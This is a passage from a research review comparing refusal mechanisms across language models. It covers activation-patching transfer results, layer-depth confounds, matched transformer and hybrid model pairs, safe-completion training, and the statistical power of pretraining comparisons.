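| Moral directions copied | Transfer for refusal | Transfer for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Random directions transferred almost nothing. A single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, gave a refusal transfer of 0.33.

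The leveling off for refusal is fairly well supported. It appeared in the original 23 pairs of requests, where transfer for 16 directions was 0.27, and in 19 new pairs, where it was 0.20. But the judgment figures come from pairs that both runs shared, so the new pairs didn't retest them. In a related comparison, judgment and refusal differed by 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39). Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether that difference is real.

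The harm direction also accounts for only a third of the full patch's effect on refusal. The rest could come from aspects of harm that a single direction misses, or from differences in topic and wording between the paired requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence that OLMo-3's refusals are insensitive to much moral content than that they depend on harm alone.

Llama's result was different. The transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, and the harm direction alone gave 0.59, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content about as broadly as its judgments do. Reblitz-Richardson checked whether several harm directions together could account for this breadth. Four of them captured no more of the moral content that drives Llama's refusals than four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

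In Qwen, the refusal transfer was 0.54, above the 0.38 for its harm direction, so refusal seems to depend on more than that direction. With only 19 pairs, however, the gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25. The study classifies Qwen as unresolved.

The evidence that GPT-OSS refuses on the basis of harm is only correlational, because no patching test was run on it. Its refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the instruction, but a value that high was close to guaranteed because both directions were computed from overlapping sets of prompts. During the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm.

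### Measuring two models at the same depth

Llama's figures come from layer 12, while the OLMo-3 figures of 0.24 and 0.66 come from layer 16. Both models have 32 layers. Reblitz-Richardson moved to the earlier layer in Llama after another apparent difference between the two models turned out to depend on depth.

That difference concerned how refusal responds when harmful content is added to a request or removed from it. If $a$ is the effect of adding it and $r$ the effect of removing it, the asymmetry is

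$$A = \frac{|a| - |r|}{|a| + |r|}$$

An asymmetry $A$ of 1 means that only adding harmful content has an effect, and −1 means that only removing it does. At layer 16 in Llama, the effect of adding harmful content was 0.142 and the effect of removing it was −0.014, so $A$ = 0.128/0.156 = 0.82. Adding harmful content seemed to push Llama toward refusing, while removing it seemed to have almost no effect. In OLMo-3, $A$ was −0.20.

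However, removing harmful content did affect Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16, so a patch there comes too late to change it. With both models measured at layer 12, the asymmetry was −0.28 in Llama and −0.54 in OLMo-3. The difference fell from 1.03 to 0.26, and the two intervals overlapped. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim that Llama has a distinctive one-way response.

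The explanation is incomplete, because adding harmful content still increased the refusal signal at layer 16, where the decision was supposedly settled. But the correction matters for other comparisons, since researchers often choose each model's layer separately.

The main contrast between Llama and OLMo-3 also shrinks when they are compared at the same depth. Qwen's judgment figure in the table is derived from its refusal transfer and the reported gap.

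| Model | Refusal | Judgment | Judgment minus refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

At layer 12, the gap is slightly smaller in OLMo-3 than in Qwen, yet Reblitz-Richardson classifies OLMo-3 as harm-based at that layer and Qwen as unresolved. Refusal transfer is still about twice as high in Llama as in OLMo-3, but the layer-12 transfers have no reported margins of error. Moving four layers within OLMo-3 changes its refusal transfer by 0.19, nearly half of the 0.42 difference between Llama and OLMo-3.

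The same layer number doesn't guarantee the same stage of computation either. If the decision occurs at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3, layer 12 is closer to the decision in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several reasonable choices.

Separate evidence suggests that Llama does differ from OLMo-3 and Qwen. Ablating its refusal direction reduced its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, ablating the refusal direction changed accuracy no more than ablating random directions did. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry information that the model also uses in moral judgments.

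### What can be learned from four different models

If this difference between Llama and OLMo-3 is real, it counts against the view that all capable models refuse on the basis of the same information, whatever the cause of the difference. But the comparison can't show whether that cause was pretraining, post-training, architecture or chance.

In Reblitz-Richardson's results, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS seem to rely on a narrow harm signal, and whether they refuse is settled late or can still change during reasoning. Llama uses broader moral content, and whether it refuses is settled early. The breadth of the information could therefore determine when refusal is settled. But Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that "a dimensionality account and a lineage account fit the same table equally well," where dimensionality means the breadth of the information and lineage means the model's family. GPT-OSS also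 differs from Llama in size, expert routing and training to reason before answering.

A feature shared by every model family is easier to interpret than one that varies between families. In all four models, activations at the last template token had about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. At the tokens of the request, they had 27 to 97 in the three models with comparable measurements. The models differ in data, tokenizer and refusal policy, so no one developer's version of these can be necessary for this drop in dimensions.

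Something the models share could still be responsible, since they are all transformers trained as chat models. The last template token is also the same for every request, so activations may vary less there than at the words of the request, whether or not the model refuses.

### Two architectures from one laboratory

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these confounds. Qwen3-Next combines attention with recurrent layers, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that it responded to changes in reasoning settings much as other Qwen3 models did. This fits the idea that a developer's training recipe has more influence than architecture, although the study measured only behavior, and Qwen3-Next's training may also have differed from that of the other models.

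Olmo Hybrid 7B and Olmo 3 7B are a closer match. Merrill and colleagues made the hybrid by replacing the windowed attention layers, three-quarters of the total, with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. Each of its heads stores information in a matrix $S$. At token $t$, it updates the matrix and reads from it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

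The matrix works like a list of values $v$ stored under keys $k$, and $q$ is the key to look up. The factor $\alpha_t$ fades everything in memory, and $\beta_t$ controls how much the head removes of the value already stored under the current key. At $\beta_t$ = 0.5, the head removes the old value completely before writing the new one.

The two models are closely related but not identical in everything else:

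| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Pretraining | 6 trillion tokens | 6 trillion tokens, with the newer data mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several custom stages | One smooth decline |
| Midtraining | Olmo 3 7B's data mix | A lightly filtered mix, larger batches and two merged runs |
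| Extension to long texts | Adjusted position encoding | No position encoding |
| SFT with reasoning | Original data | Added tool-use data and new reasoning examples |
| SFT without reasoning, and DPO | Same data | Same data |

The known differences within this pair are much smaller than those between Llama and OLMo, though the pair still isn't a perfect test of architecture. The fairest comparison would use the versions after DPO, because Merrill and colleagues had not finished the reinforcement learning stage for the hybrid. The two residual streams differ in width, so comparing their refusal directions would require a map from one to the other.

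Even with perfectly matched data, architecture could affect refusal indirectly by changing a model's general abilities. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, with 49% fewer tokens. After DPO, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6 versus 69.1) but lower on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (57.3 versus 69.3). If the hybrid refused differently, the reason could be the way its layers compute refusal, or that it knows more and reasons less well. Comparing intermediate checkpoints with similar scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

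Merrill and colleagues say they did not study how the change of architecture affects safety. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) later treated the models as a matched pair, but compared how well they predict text. The hybrid gave the correct word about 4% more probability than the transformer did when that word was a content word such as a noun, and about 2% more when it was a function word such as "the". The hybrid's advantage nearly disappeared when the text repeated an earlier passage.

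The hybrid was also better at recalling which of two people had which role. This might help with requests whose harmfulness depends on who is doing what to whom, but the study didn't test that. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a comparison of how the two models refuse. The refusal direction that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred into a hybrid, Zamba2, came from another laboratory's transformer.

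NVIDIA has also released a transformer and a hybrid for comparison, but Li and Merrill point out that these also differ in normalization, position encoding, attention settings and activation functions. Merrill and colleagues trained smaller transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, under controlled conditions, and these may be more useful. Giving them the same refusal training would be a test that requires much less compute than repeating Olmo Hybrid, though the results might not hold for larger models.

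### Two kinds of safety training in one laboratory

OpenAI has compared two kinds of safety training on the same architecture. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two variants of a model similar to o4-mini, using the same pretraining text, amount of safety training and other post-training data. One variant learned to refuse or comply depending on the user's apparent intent, while the other learned to give as much help as the safety policy allowed.

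In the second method, reinforcement learning scores each answer by multiplying its helpfulness $h$ by its safety $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. To use invented numbers, a complete answer might have $h$ = 1 but $s$ = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have $h$ = 0.1 and $s$ = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the risk and offers a safe alternative might have $h$ = 0.6 and $s$ = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to avoid unsafe details without declining the whole request.

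Yuan and colleagues tested both variants on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. In a separate evaluation of prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of the new variant's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained variant's.

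The same study also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, which differ in architecture, data and general ability as well as safety training. The reviewers' safety ratings rose from 85% for o3 to 90% for GPT-5. The extra two points can't be attributed to any one of the other changes, because safety training may itself work better in a more capable model. From this comparison alone, readers could not tell how much of the improvement came from safety training.

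The controlled pair is good evidence that safety training changes behavior, but the new method differs in several ways, including its example answers and its reward. According to the paper, both variants had the same pretraining text, but they may not have started from the same trained weights. If they came from separate pretraining runs, some of the difference in their answers could be due to chance.

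Yuan and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, but the refusal-trained variant might have a clearer refusal direction because its training sharply separates refusing from complying. Labunets's work on refusal openings suggests another reason to expect this. If safe completions begin in more varied ways than refusals do, their signal should spread over more directions. If both variants started from the same weights, OpenAI could test these predictions without fitting a map between the two models.

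### Why changes in post-training are easier to detect

Neither pair can show whether the same safety training affects different architectures differently. To test that, researchers need to combine every architecture with every training method and repeat the pretraining. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers pretrain two architectures, A and B, three times each with different seeds. They then apply two post-training methods separately to each of the six base models, which produces 12 chat models. They score each chat model from 0 to 1, for example by the share of harmful requests it refuses.

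| Pretraining run | Method 1 | Method 2 | Average | Method 2 minus method 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| A, seed 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| A, seed 3 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| B, seed 4 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| B, seed 5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| B, seed 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Architecture B scores 0.04 higher on average than A, and method 2 scores 0.04 higher than method 1, but the evidence for these two effects is very different.

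To estimate the effect of architecture, the researchers have to compare different pretraining runs. Within each architecture, the run averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the architectures, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.041$$

The estimated effect is therefore about as large as its standard error. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from about −0.07 to 0.15, so we can't tell from this experiment which architecture scores higher.

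The effect of the method can be measured within each run by subtracting one chat model's score from the other's. Both chat models from seed 3 have fairly high scores, for example, but the subtraction removes whatever made their base model unusual. The six differences have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the standard error of their mean is 0.018/√6 ≈ 0.007. The 95% interval for the mean difference is about 0.02 to 0.06, which is clear evidence that method 2 produces higher scores.

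With one pretraining run of each architecture, as with Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the standard error of the architecture effect would be 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071. For an effect of 0.04 to be twice its standard error, researchers would need 13 runs of each architecture. At about 745 GPU-hours per run, Chang and colleagues' figure for a 1-billion-parameter model, the 26 runs would take about 19,000 GPU-hours.

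Giving both architectures the same seed probably wouldn't help much, since sharing a seed explained little of the agreement between Chang and colleagues' models.

The experiment shows no sign that the method works differently in the two architectures. Method 2 adds 0.04 on average in both A and B. This comparison also uses differences within runs, and it is more precise than the one for architecture alone, with a standard error of about 0.016 compared with 0.041. Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of a training method did depend on the base model, but they had only one base model from each family.

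Published research is therefore likely to find more effects of post-training than of architecture, even if both matter equally. Effects of pretraining data are not similarly easier to study than effects of architecture, because changing the data from the start also requires a new pretraining run. For data used late in pretraining, researchers can avoid repeating the whole run by starting several versions from one checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did with safety text.
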